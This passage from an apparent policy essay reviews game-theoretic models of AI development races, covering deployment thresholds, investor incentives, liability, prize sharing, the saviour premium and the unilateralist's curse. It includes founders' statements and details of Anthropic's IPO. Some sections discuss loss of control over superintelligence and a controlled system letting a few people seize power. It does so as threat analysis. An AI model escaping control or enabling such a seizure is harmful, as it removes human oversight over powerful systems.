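The difference in timing matters less than it seems. Abraham and colleagues also assume that a catastrophe hurts both countries equally and that a second country accelerating adds nothing to the danger, so k is zero in the notation above. Mutual restraint can still be stable in their model because it allows an outcome in which neither country accelerates. Tan compares leading only with following. If Tan's states could also count on each other to wait, restraint would be stable throughout the suicide region, because deployment there leaves the leader worse off than if nobody deployed.

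Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their game would change if two countries accelerating were more dangerous than one. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds cumulative existential and systemic risks to a race model and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

A second model by Abraham and colleagues bears more directly on takeoff speed. In every round, the two countries choose again between restraint and acceleration, and AGI may arrive before the next round. Until it does, they earn something from ordinary AI progress. Both begin with restraint, but if one accelerates, both accelerate from then on.

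Suppose, as in the background section, that accelerating alone is worth 16, and that the shared loss is 10, which is too small to make restraint stable if the countries choose only once. Suppose also that in each round without AGI, the countries earn 3 each if both show restraint and 2 each if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 5. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, the formulas give a value of 27 for continued restraint and about 12 for breaking the agreement. If the chance is 80 percent, restraint is worth 0.75 and breaking the agreement is worth 3.9. All four values leave out what each country would expect from an even contest for AGI. When there will probably be no later round, the prospect of losing the later rewards of cooperation does little to deter a country from breaking the agreement.

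A round is the time a country needs to notice what the other has done and respond. A takeoff that lasts several years contains many rounds, but one that lasts a few months might contain only one or two, so each country would be close to making a single choice.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene. The same speed could make existing methods of control useless, so anyone who races because they expect a decisive advantage should also expect a high risk of losing control. They add that even a controlled superintelligence could let the few people in charge of it seize power at home, so a democracy that won the race might still lose the democratic government it was trying to protect.

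In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than a catastrophe. It therefore goes ahead. If inspections or an agreement lowered the chance of China building it to below 10 percent, holding back would be the safer choice.

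This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still work. Their payoff table gives each state 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0, as their description implies, a state should cooperate whenever it sees more than an 11 percent chance that the other will. That threshold rises as the benefit of mutual restraint shrinks, so a government that valued mutual restraint at 3 instead of 10 would need to be more than 50 percent sure.

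It is less clear whether inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work. Katzke and Futerman borrow a test from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when military uses of a technology are easy to distinguish from civilian ones and are not integrated into the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails this test but think a project to build superintelligence would pass. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in their own essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognizable. The test has become harder to pass since 2024 because AI companies now automate their research with the same kinds of models and chips that serve their customers. Inspectors could therefore learn little from seeing a large data center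 about whether it was doing research or serving customers.

### A leader, a laggard and an uncertain race

In the models so far, the two sides are equals, but Roussel and colleagues let one state be ahead. Each state can race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which removes that risk but slows the state down. A state that pauses while its rival races can still win, but it is less likely to. Winning safely is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe can be any multiple of that.

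The parameter σ stands for technological uncertainty. When it is small, a slight advantage almost settles the race, so σ does the same job as decisiveness did in the previous section, but in reverse. Their formulas give these thresholds for the cost of a catastrophe:

| Situation | Mutual pause is stable above | Mutual race is unstable above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, σ of 0.1, loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
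| The same, but σ is 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first, but a safe loser gets 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The same as the first, but racing brings a 40% risk | 0.2 | 39 |
| The same as the first, but one state leads by 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

In the first row, a state would keep to a mutual pause if it thought a catastrophe was more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It would pause while its rival raced only if it thought a catastrophe was nearly nine times as bad. Between those values, its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

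Greater uncertainty and a better outcome for the loser both make restraint easier. A fast takeoff would probably make restraint harder, because a small lead would matter more and second place would be worth less.

In the fourth row, racing is more dangerous. A mutual pause becomes stable at a much lower cost of catastrophe, 0.2 instead of 1.6, but a race becomes far harder to leave, because each bit of safety a state gives up makes it faster. When racing carries a 15 percent risk, a state that pauses alone still has an 18 percent chance of winning. When the risk is 40 percent, racing is so much faster that this chance falls to 2 percent, and a lone pause hardly changes which AI comes first. In practice, riskier development is not always faster by the same amount, so the threshold of 39 for leaving a race indicates the direction of the effect more than its size.

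When one developer has a clear lead, the leader may pause while the laggard races, an outcome that the symmetrical models cannot produce. This happens if a catastrophe is between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader already has an 88 percent chance of winning an even contest, so it has little to gain from taking risks and pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard races because doing so against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. A leader's caution can therefore tempt a laggard to take risks, unless the laggard fears a catastrophe enough to pause too.

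Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear such a catastrophe. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration later that year, and to the AI safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. These are signs of concern, but none of them measures the quantity in the model, which is how bad governments think a catastrophe would be compared with winning. The paper also says that there is currently little room for a moratorium. Two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

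### Warning shots, liability and a shared prize

Tan expects a warning shot, meaning a serious but survivable AI accident, to change developers' behavior little, though many people hope it would make them more cautious. Tan's example is a trading system that sets off a financial crash while trying to maximize returns. Such an accident may convince developers that D is larger than they thought, but D no longer affects their decision.

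An accident could also convince developers that π, the chance of control, is lower, which would still raise Tan's deployment threshold. If their estimate of π fell from 50 to 25 percent, the threshold would rise from 20 to 40. This modest increase comes from the smaller chance of enjoying the prize, not from fear of the disaster. A public accident could raise the threshold much more by changing what developers expect of each other. If it lowered a developer's estimate of the chance that its rival would go ahead from 100 to 50 percent, the developer's threshold would rise from 20 to 70 with D at 100, or to 520 with D at 1,000. But if each developer blamed the accident on its rival's poor safety, both might hurry instead.

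Tan also doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That objection is decisive in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt a pause can work with the same payoffs if it gives each side enough confidence that the other will pause too.

Tan's own proposals would change the payoffs directly. Under private liability, a regulator would require the leader to put up a large sum before deployment, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account. Only the leader can lose this money, so it does not cancel out. With D at 100 and a 50 percent chance of control, a liability of 200, or twice D, would raise the deployment threshold from 20 to 220, the level a planner acting for both states would choose. A liability of 100 would raise it to 120, which is enough to close the suicide region.

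These figures assume that the leader pays only if control fails. Elsewhere Tan says the leader should forfeit the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. This is more practical, since nobody could collect after an existential catastrophe. It also requires less money. If the leader is certain to forfeit it, a sum of 100 is enough to raise the threshold for uncertified deployment to 220.

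Tan acknowledges that no company or state could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and presents liability as most useful for disasters that people would survive. Any amount helps somewhat. But the players in the model are sovereign states, and no existing regulator could make both the United States and China pay. Liability is easier to imagine between companies in one country.

Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to deploy first, and an equal split removes it because neither state gains anything by leading. If the follower receives a share S of V, the deployment threshold becomes I / ((1 − 2S) × π). Giving the follower 20 percent raises the threshold only from 20 to 33. The suicide region closes only when the follower gets about 45 percent if D is 100, or 49.5 percent if D is 1,000.

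Tan suggests a windfall clause, a binding promise made in advance to share the gains from AGI. The difficulty is making the winner keep it. After a slow takeoff, the loser might still be able to withhold chips, markets or military cooperation from a winner that broke its word. Developers most need the promise when a fast takeoff would give the winner a decisive advantage, but nobody could then force the winner to share, and a loser that foresaw this would have no reason to rely on the promise.

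Verification has a similar weakness. Tan expects it to calm the race as long as it shows that the rival is far from being able to deploy. A leader that knows this can consider the full harm of a catastrophe and wait. But once inspections show that a rival is close, the side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system rather than accept defeat. If takeoff takes several years, inspections may reassure both sides for a long time. If it takes three months, one inspection could reassure a laggard and the next could alarm it.

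## Investors and outcomes in which money loses its value

Frontier AI companies depend on outside money, so what investors count as a loss affects how much risk a developer can take. The economist James Miller compares investing in such a company to betting on whether an asteroid will destroy the Earth. A self-interested gambler should bet everything on a miss, because if the asteroid hits, nobody will be alive to care about the lost money. In an interview with MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, Miller applied the same logic to shares in a company that will either make its investors extremely rich or make money worthless. Such an investor leaves the disaster out of the comparison, much as the rival states do in Tan's model.

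### The outcome that investors leave out

Miller first set out the argument in 2012, in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*. A firm that tries to build AGI may fail and lose its investors' money. It may make them rich by building an AI it can control. Or it may set off an intelligence explosion after which money has no value, which could happen because everyone is dead, because scarcity has ended, or because whoever is in charge ignores old property rights. If money loses its value for any of these reasons, people who bought shares beforehand are no better off for having done so.

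Miller imagines two research plans, each with a 98 percent chance of failure, a 1 percent chance of riches and a 1 percent chance of an intelligence explosion. The explosion would bring utopia under one plan and kill everyone under the other. A small investor values the firm's shares equally under both plans, so if the deadly plan is slightly cheaper, the firm will find it easier to raise money for that one.

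Investors could push a firm away from safety tools. Suppose a firm that succeeds in building AGI can choose between making a profit and setting off an intelligence explosion. If its programmers know how to make an explosion go well, everyone involved, including the shareholders, would prefer utopia to profit. Investors who foresee this expect no return and don't invest. If any explosion would be deadly, they can trust the firm to choose profit. A firm that needs capital therefore has a reason to pick a design that doesn't work with the safety tools, although this makes an accidental explosion more dangerous.

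### Why the more dangerous plan can attract more capital

In the interview, Miller describes a founder whose plan is too likely to fail to attract investors. The founder switches to an "evil alternative" with the same chance of success, under which failure would destroy humanity. Miller gives no figures, but simple ones show why this could work:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fivefold return | 10% | 10% |
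| Chance of ordinary failure | 90% | 0% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0% | 90% |
| Average return per dollar if money keeps its value | 0.5 | 5 |

A government bond that repays $1.05 for each dollar is a better investment than Plan A, which returns 50 cents on average. Under Plan B, the bond is worthless whenever the shares are, so the shares beat it in every case where the investor can still spend the proceeds. The last row follows from

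average return = chance of success × payoff / (1 − chance of catastrophe)

A plan with a 10 percent chance of a fivefold return therefore becomes more attractive than the bond once its chance of catastrophe passes 52 percent.

Miller also considers a firm that writes thousands of self-improving programs in the hope that one will make it rich. Suppose doing so changes the odds from 50 percent success and 50 percent failure to 1 percent success, 1 percent failure and 98 percent catastrophe. Investors who ignore the catastrophe see even odds in both cases and are equally willing to buy shares.

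These results depend on which outcome the catastrophe replaces. In Plan B it replaces ordinary failure, but a careless firm might instead lose control of an AI that would otherwise have made it rich. If half of Plan A's 10 percent chance of success becomes a chance of catastrophe, the average return falls from 0.5 to 0.26. Investors would then want the firm to spend money on control even if they ignored extinction, because they could not get rich unless the firm kept control of its AI.

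### What one investor's refusal would change

Luke Muehlhauser, who conducted the interview, objected that investors, unlike people facing an asteroid, can refuse to fund the dangerous project and encourage others to refuse too.

Miller replied with a story about a mine that probably contains mithril, a precious metal. Digging there might wake a monster that would destroy civilization. If one investor refuses to fund the dig, someone who doesn't believe in monsters will probably fund it instead. The mine may not need any one person's money, and if this expedition fails, another will follow. Each investor bears the risk whatever they do, so they might as well share in the profits. Like a self-interested developer, such an investor considers only how much they themselves add to the risk, which Miller thinks is close to zero for most investors.

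Suppose an investor values avoiding a catastrophe at $10 million, and refusing to invest in an AI project lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion. Refusing is then worth one cent to that investor. If 100 million people each had the same effect and all refused, the risk would fall by 10 percentage points, which would be worth $1 million to each of them. So the investors might all prefer that nobody fund the project, yet each could still buy shares because refusing alone is worth so little.

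Miller's reply works less well for large investors, especially those that supply more than money. Anthropic went public in November 2026. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock around the same time, and Broadcom, which supplies the company with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion. Anthropic could probably replace Broadcom's money more easily than its equipment, so Broadcom might slow Anthropic down if it refused to do business with it at all.

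Miller applies similar reasoning to competing firms. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and that if it is hard, a rival has a 90 percent chance of destroying the world. A firm's own choices matter only if the rival does not destroy the world. In those cases, AGI is easy to control 91 percent of the time, so the firm should plan as if that were the probability. It will then build a more powerful system than it would without a rival. The rival reasons the same way, which makes the world more dangerous and gives the first firm a reason to build an even more powerful system.

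### How the argument depends on takeoff speed

In a reply published with Miller's chapter, Hanson accepted the logic but called the assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". They require a single public company to build the entire system in one go and succeed before anyone else can react. Hanson expected many firms to make gradual progress instead. Miller conceded to MIRI that the analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks an explosion is sufficiently unlikely. He still saw a significant chance that AI would go from human level to something vastly smarter within days.

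By the formula above, if catastrophe replaces ordinary failure, a 1 percent chance of it raises the average return that investors see by 1 percent. A 10 percent chance raises it by 11 percent, a 25 percent chance by a third, and a 50 percent chance doubles it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Even an investor who accepted the higher figure should see at most a modest distortion in any one company's shares. Part of that risk comes from other developers, and a catastrophe caused by another developer does not make the company's ordinary failures less likely in the cases where money survives.

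A slow takeoff weakens the effect in another way, because an early accident could ruin a company while its shareholders' money still has value. If some of Plan B's disasters are of this kind, its advantage quickly disappears:

| Share of Plan B's disasters after which money keeps its value | Average return |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 25% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0.5 |

Plan B becomes a worse investment than the bond once this share exceeds 42 percent. In a takeoff of days or weeks, there might be no survivable accident before the fatal one, so the first row would be the most accurate.

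Shareholders would still give too little weight to disasters that humanity survives, because they can lose no more than they invested. A disaster that bankrupts the company costs them the same as an ordinary business failure, however many people it harms. Insurance is unlikely to cover the rest of the damage. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

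### Spending the money instead

Miller's investor chooses between shares and bonds, but most people can also spend their money now. A dollar invested in Plan B has a 10 percent chance of becoming five dollars and is otherwise worthless, so on average it buys 50 cents' worth of goods, while a dollar spent today buys a dollar's worth. Plan B may therefore beat every other investment and still be a worse use of money than spending it now.

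The prospect of a catastrophe could therefore shrink total investment while shifting the rest toward the most dangerous firms. The shift would matter more for pension funds and other institutions, which have to invest their money somewhere. *Miller's Singularity Rising*, Hanson's review of a later book by Miller, describes Miller's related argument that AI development might slow just before an expected explosion if investors think everyone will gain or lose equally, whether or not they invested.

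Impatience can also weaken efforts to prevent a catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare the risk that one person dies with the risk that humanity does. If m is the yearly chance of one's own death and M the yearly chance of human extinction, a selfish person gives a benefit t years away this much weight:

(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t

When valuing a future benefit, people who care about their descendants can partly or fully disregard their own risk of death (m), because their children may enjoy the benefit in their place. They can't disregard the risk of extinction (M) in this way, because extinction would kill their descendants too. For a family that stays the same size, a benefit 20 years away keeps 82 percent of its value if the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, but only 36 percent if it is 5 percent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the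 threat of extinction, the less incentive people have to invest in avoiding it.

In the model, such a family can expect to last 1/M years, where M is the yearly risk. Cutting that risk from 2 percent to 1 percent adds 50 years, but cutting it from 10 percent to 9 percent adds only about one. The gain is smaller at higher risk because the family faces the danger again every year. A takeoff might instead be a danger that humanity faces only once. Removing one percentage point of a one-time risk saves 1 percent of the future whether the total risk is 2 percent or 10 percent, so a high risk would not weaken the incentive to reduce it.

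### AI shares as insurance

People who fear AI may also buy AI shares to protect themselves from it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that could lose much of its income to AI. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and the tests, and AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper.

Each year there is a small chance of a singularity, meaning a sudden jump in what AI can produce. Unless it causes extinction, total consumption rises by half, but the household's share falls by half, so the household consumes a quarter less. Most of the gains go to owners of private stakes in AI firms. The household can't buy those stakes, but it can buy AI shares on the stock market. The singularity multiplies the dividends on these shares by 3.2 and those on other shares by only 1.2.

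AI shares therefore pay best just when the household most needs money. With the degree of caution that the model assumes, a dollar is worth about three times as much to the household after its consumption has fallen by a quarter. The household will pay extra for AI shares in advance, as it would for insurance. The table shows how many times its yearly dividend a share costs:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
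|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

With a 1 percent annual chance of a singularity, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends. An AI company could then raise the same sum by selling half as many shares, and its high share price would partly reflect fear that AI might reduce people's incomes. Members of the public who bought the shares as insurance against a singularity would be helping to fund it.

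Extinction risk lowers the price of AI shares in Chen's model, although it made Plan B more attractive. The two results are consistent because the catastrophe in Plan B replaces a failure in which the investor would have lost everything anyway, while in Chen's model it replaces the singularity in which AI shares would have paid the most.

The insurance motive also grows with the size of the jump. In an extreme case, total consumption rises tenfold and the household's share falls to a twentieth, which halves what it consumes. Demand for protection is then so strong that the model has no finite price for AI shares. Government transfers would remove much of this demand. If the government taxed 30 percent of the AI owners' consumption and gave the money to the household, it would consume 3.5 times as much as before the singularity, even if over a quarter of the tax were wasted. A believable promise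 to share the gains from AI could therefore lower the price of AI shares and raise AI companies' cost of capital.

There is little evidence that any of this affects real share prices. The technology-heavy Nasdaq rose about 50 percent more than the broader S&P 500 between 2015 and 2026, but higher profits could explain that too. The paper also argues that households without insurance might want to block AI development even when it would benefit society overall. Chen warns that this result is wrong as stated and holds only if extinction risk is left out.

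Chen and Miller make opposite assumptions about ownership. AI shares can insure people against a singularity only if companies still pay dividends afterwards and shareholders can still spend them. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues against the common claim that money won't matter after AGI. If the essay is right, shareholders have a reason to care what kind of explosion their company sets off, because they could keep their wealth only if people survive it. By contrast, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that owning capital would keep people in charge of a competitive AI economy, even after a slow takeoff. On that view, shares might lose their value gradually, without any explosion.

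### Companies with controlling founders

Hanson also thought Miller had chosen the wrong kind of company. He thought an ambitious, high-risk AI project was more likely to come from a private firm than a publicly traded one, and controlling shareholders manage 83 percent of private firms. Such owners would probably consider outcomes in which money is worthless. Unlike small investors, they can also change how much risk the company takes, so it makes no sense for them to treat the risk of catastrophe as fixed.

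Today's AI companies do not fit neatly into either group. Mark Zuckerberg has extra votes at Meta, a listed company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Anthropic's seven founders together hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and no right to any profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before the sale, also describes a trust that chooses most of the company's board and whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic told buyers they generally would not be able to affect the outcome of any vote, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

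Small shareholders can influence Anthropic through its share price, even if they can never outvote its founders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the offering and, by Zinner's account, expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Revenue will cover some of the difference, but the gap is large enough that the company has reason to care what investors will pay for its shares.

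Anthropic had warned those investors at length. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company's list of risks ran to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when Meta went public. The list included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still paid $83 a share, and the price closed at $88.91 on November 20. Miller's argument would explain this, but investors may instead have thought a catastrophe very unlikely or the expected profits worth the risk.

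One part of Miller's argument fits Anthropic poorly. Miller expected investors to avoid a firm that might give up profit for the good of humanity, but they have funded Anthropic, whose legal form requires it to balance shareholders' returns against the good of humanity. Investors may have judged that a good outcome for humanity would also be profitable, or that a utopia without money was too remote to matter.

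Anthropic's founders have less to gain financially than their control of the company suggests. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of them, which would leave each with about $4 billion. Unlike a small shareholder, they could slow Anthropic down if they thought a catastrophe likely enough. But if they expected a rival to go ahead, they could still decide, like the investors in Miller's mine, that holding back would save nobody.

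## The belief that one's own lab is safer

A founder who expects a careless rival to finish first may think that holding back would make a catastrophe more likely, because the rival would be in charge at the decisive moment and more likely to lose control of the AI. A founder who believes this can see the danger of AI as a reason to race.

### The saviour premium

In Tan's main model, both states are equally likely to keep control of their AI, so the size of the catastrophe drops out of the decision to go first. Tan then supposes that a state thinks its own chance of control is higher than its rival's. Going first is now better than following by

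own chance of control × V − I + D × (own chance of control − rival's chance of control)

where V is the prize, I the investment and D the catastrophe cost. Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the expected harm that a developer thinks it prevents by getting there before its rival.

Suppose D is 1,000 and a developer estimates its own chance of control at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.8. The premium is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. If the investment is 10, the developer will go first even for a prize worth nothing, because leading has an expected value of −110, compared with −200 for following. If it thought both developers equally safe, it would need a prize of about 11. The premium grows with D, so among developers who think themselves safer, those who think a catastrophe would be worst have the most reason to hurry.

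The same term would discourage a developer from going first if it thought its rival was safer. With the two chances swapped, going first would make sense only if the prize exceeded about 138.

Like Tan's main result, this one assumes that the rival will certainly deploy. If the rival has only a 50 percent chance of deploying, holding back carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe (half of 20 percent), the same as going first, and the premium disappears. If the chance is 25 percent, going first adds 50 to expected harm. A developer that races to protect the world therefore has to believe both that someone else will build the AI anyway and that they would do it less safely.

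### What founders have said

Founders of several AI companies have expressed one or both of these beliefs. Demis Hassabis told Fortune that DeepMind, which he co-founded in 2010, wanted to be the first to build AGI. According to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis hoped to manage the risks by bringing the best AI developers into a single team.

Others did not want that team to belong to Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They launched OpenAI that December. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports Musk's later testimony that Google co-founder Larry Page had said it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity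 as long as AI survived. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman planned to require the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

Anthropic's founding team had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that a safety-minded company has to work with the most advanced models, because the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier "than to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) adds that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers.

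Musk gave a similar reason for starting xAI. According to CMSWire's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*, he said that AGI was going to happen, that a spectator could do little to influence it, and that a participant could create a "hopefully better" alternative to Google DeepMind or OpenAI and Microsoft.

Distrust of existing developers thus helped to produce new ones, and most of the racing models described earlier predict that more competitors mean less safety. The founders may have been sincere, but the argument also suits anyone who wants to build AGI for profit or prestige. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer implied Musk's safety concerns sharpened whenever someone else was in charge. Musk told the court that AI had to be kept away from people trying to make money on it, then acknowledged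 that xAI is a for-profit company. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that becoming a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

### Why takeoff speed matters

If takeoff is so fast that the first system settles the outcome, it matters a great deal who builds that system. In a slower takeoff, other people may have time to correct a careless developer's mistakes. If they could stop half of all failures from becoming catastrophes, regardless of which developer was responsible, the premium in the example would fall from 100 to 50. If they could stop 90 percent, it would fall to 10, just enough to cover the investment.

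A slow takeoff also gives the rival time to deploy its own AI later. If both developers eventually deploy and their systems fail independently, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28 percent, compared with 20 percent if the safer developer stays out. The safer developer then adds 80 of expected harm instead of preventing 100. Being first protects the world from a rival's AI only if the winner can stop the rival from deploying, which is most plausible when takeoff is very fast.

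But a very fast takeoff could also reduce the difference in safety between developers. *Core views on AI safety* describes three possibilities, in which making AI safe is fairly easy, takes substantial effort, or is essentially impossible. A developer's extra care matters most in the second case. If the two chances of control are 0.99 and 0.98, or 0.02 and 0.01, the premium is only 10. Katzke and Futerman warn that rapid gains in capability could make existing control methods useless, which implies that a fast takeoff would move every developer toward the third case. Anthropic says that in such a world its job would be to gather evidence of the danger and raise the alarm, which is quite different from trying to finish first.

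### The unilateralist's curse

If several companies each believe that their own chance of control is 0.9 and everyone else's is 0.8, at most one of them can be right. The company that goes first has probably overestimated its own safety.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe this selection effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people can each take an action that would affect everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the action would do good or harm. The person with the highest estimate is the most likely to act, so a group in which anyone can act alone will act too often. This happens even though nobody is selfish, and even if their estimates are not too optimistic on average.

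In their model, each estimate is the action's true value plus a random error. If p is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16 percent chance of making the mistake.

| People able to act | Chance that at least one acts |
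|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

One of their historical examples resembles the reasoning of AI founders. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium fission might make an enormously powerful bomb possible, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

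Tan presents the saviour premium as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but they are different. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, while the premium exists only because the developers differ. The premium can also rest on accurate beliefs, whereas the curse gives a reason to expect that whoever goes first has inflated ones.

For instance, suppose five developers all have a true chance of control of 80 percent, and each estimates its own chance with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the most confident of the five will put its chance at about 92 percent. If it judges its rivals correctly and D is 1,000, it will estimate a saviour premium of about 116 when the real premium is zero. The developers probably share some errors, because they use similar methods and read much of the same research, and this would weaken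 the effect.

The unilateralist's curse is worse when an action is irreversible, so it should matter more in a fast takeoff than in one that people could still interrupt. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people subject to the curse should share their evidence, defer to a group decision, or demand a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it alone. In one of their examples, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead if they estimate the value to be above zero, but if four people are each able to act, each should wait for an estimate above 1. They also cite the biologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could settle the safety questions together, which they did at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

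A group decision among AI companies would have its own bias. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was harmful. A vote among frontier developers would leave out everyone who decided against starting a frontier AI company.

The curse can also work against caution. If a pause requires every company to take part, a single company that wrongly thinks the pause is harmful can prevent it. With five companies, each with the same 16 percent chance of error, a worthwhile pause would fail 58 percent of the time.

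The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* rejects the idea that acting alone is usually a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them have produced a good deal of progress, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. The world could also survive the failures of most past mavericks, so their record is a poor guide to decisions about an irreversible takeoff.

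### How racing can use up a safety advantage

In the example above, the two chances of control are fixed, but a developer that hurries to stay ahead may lower its own. If hurrying cuts its chance from 0.9 to 0.75 while its rival's stays at 0.8, it becomes the more dangerous of the two.

The developer might not notice a problem if its rival hurries as well. Suppose the race lowers the developer's chance of control to 0.75 and its rival's to 0.7. The developer is still safer than its rival and still sees a saviour premium of 50. But it now has a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, more than the 20 percent its careless rival would have had without the race. Both developers could be right about which of them is safer and still make the world more dangerous by competing.

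A careful company can speed up its rivals even when it holds back. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Mallaby writes that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT later that year because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is wartime". In 2025 he said that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it becomes a race, as Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports.

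Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, made the same criticism of the company in an open letter on December 1, 2026. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic thinks it must stay ahead because only it will take the right precautions, and that this belief has sped up the race and made it harder for companies to cooperate (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*).

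### The case for a careful leader

Some developers may actually be safer than others. If a rival is certain to go ahead and is twice as likely to lose control, and a safer developer would shut it out by winning, then the safer developer doubles the chance of catastrophe by holding back. Also, if conscientious people followed a rule never to build frontier AI, only people who ignored the rule would build it.

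A careful leader might influence its rivals for the better. Amodei describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. In September 2026 he committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. A leader can also use its lead to do safety research, as in Tan's model when inspections show that the rival is far behind. However, a company that has to cut corners to get ahead may have little lead left to use this way.

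Sharing safety methods would achieve some of the same benefits without a race. If the safer developer's help raised its rival's chance of control from 0.8 to 0.88, the premium would fall from 100 to 20, and a win by the rival would be less dangerous. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that companies collaborate on safety research for similar reasons. A developer that wanted to win only because its rivals were unsafe should welcome sharing, so refusing to share methods that would not speed up its rivals would be evidence of other motives.

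### What would show that one lab is safer

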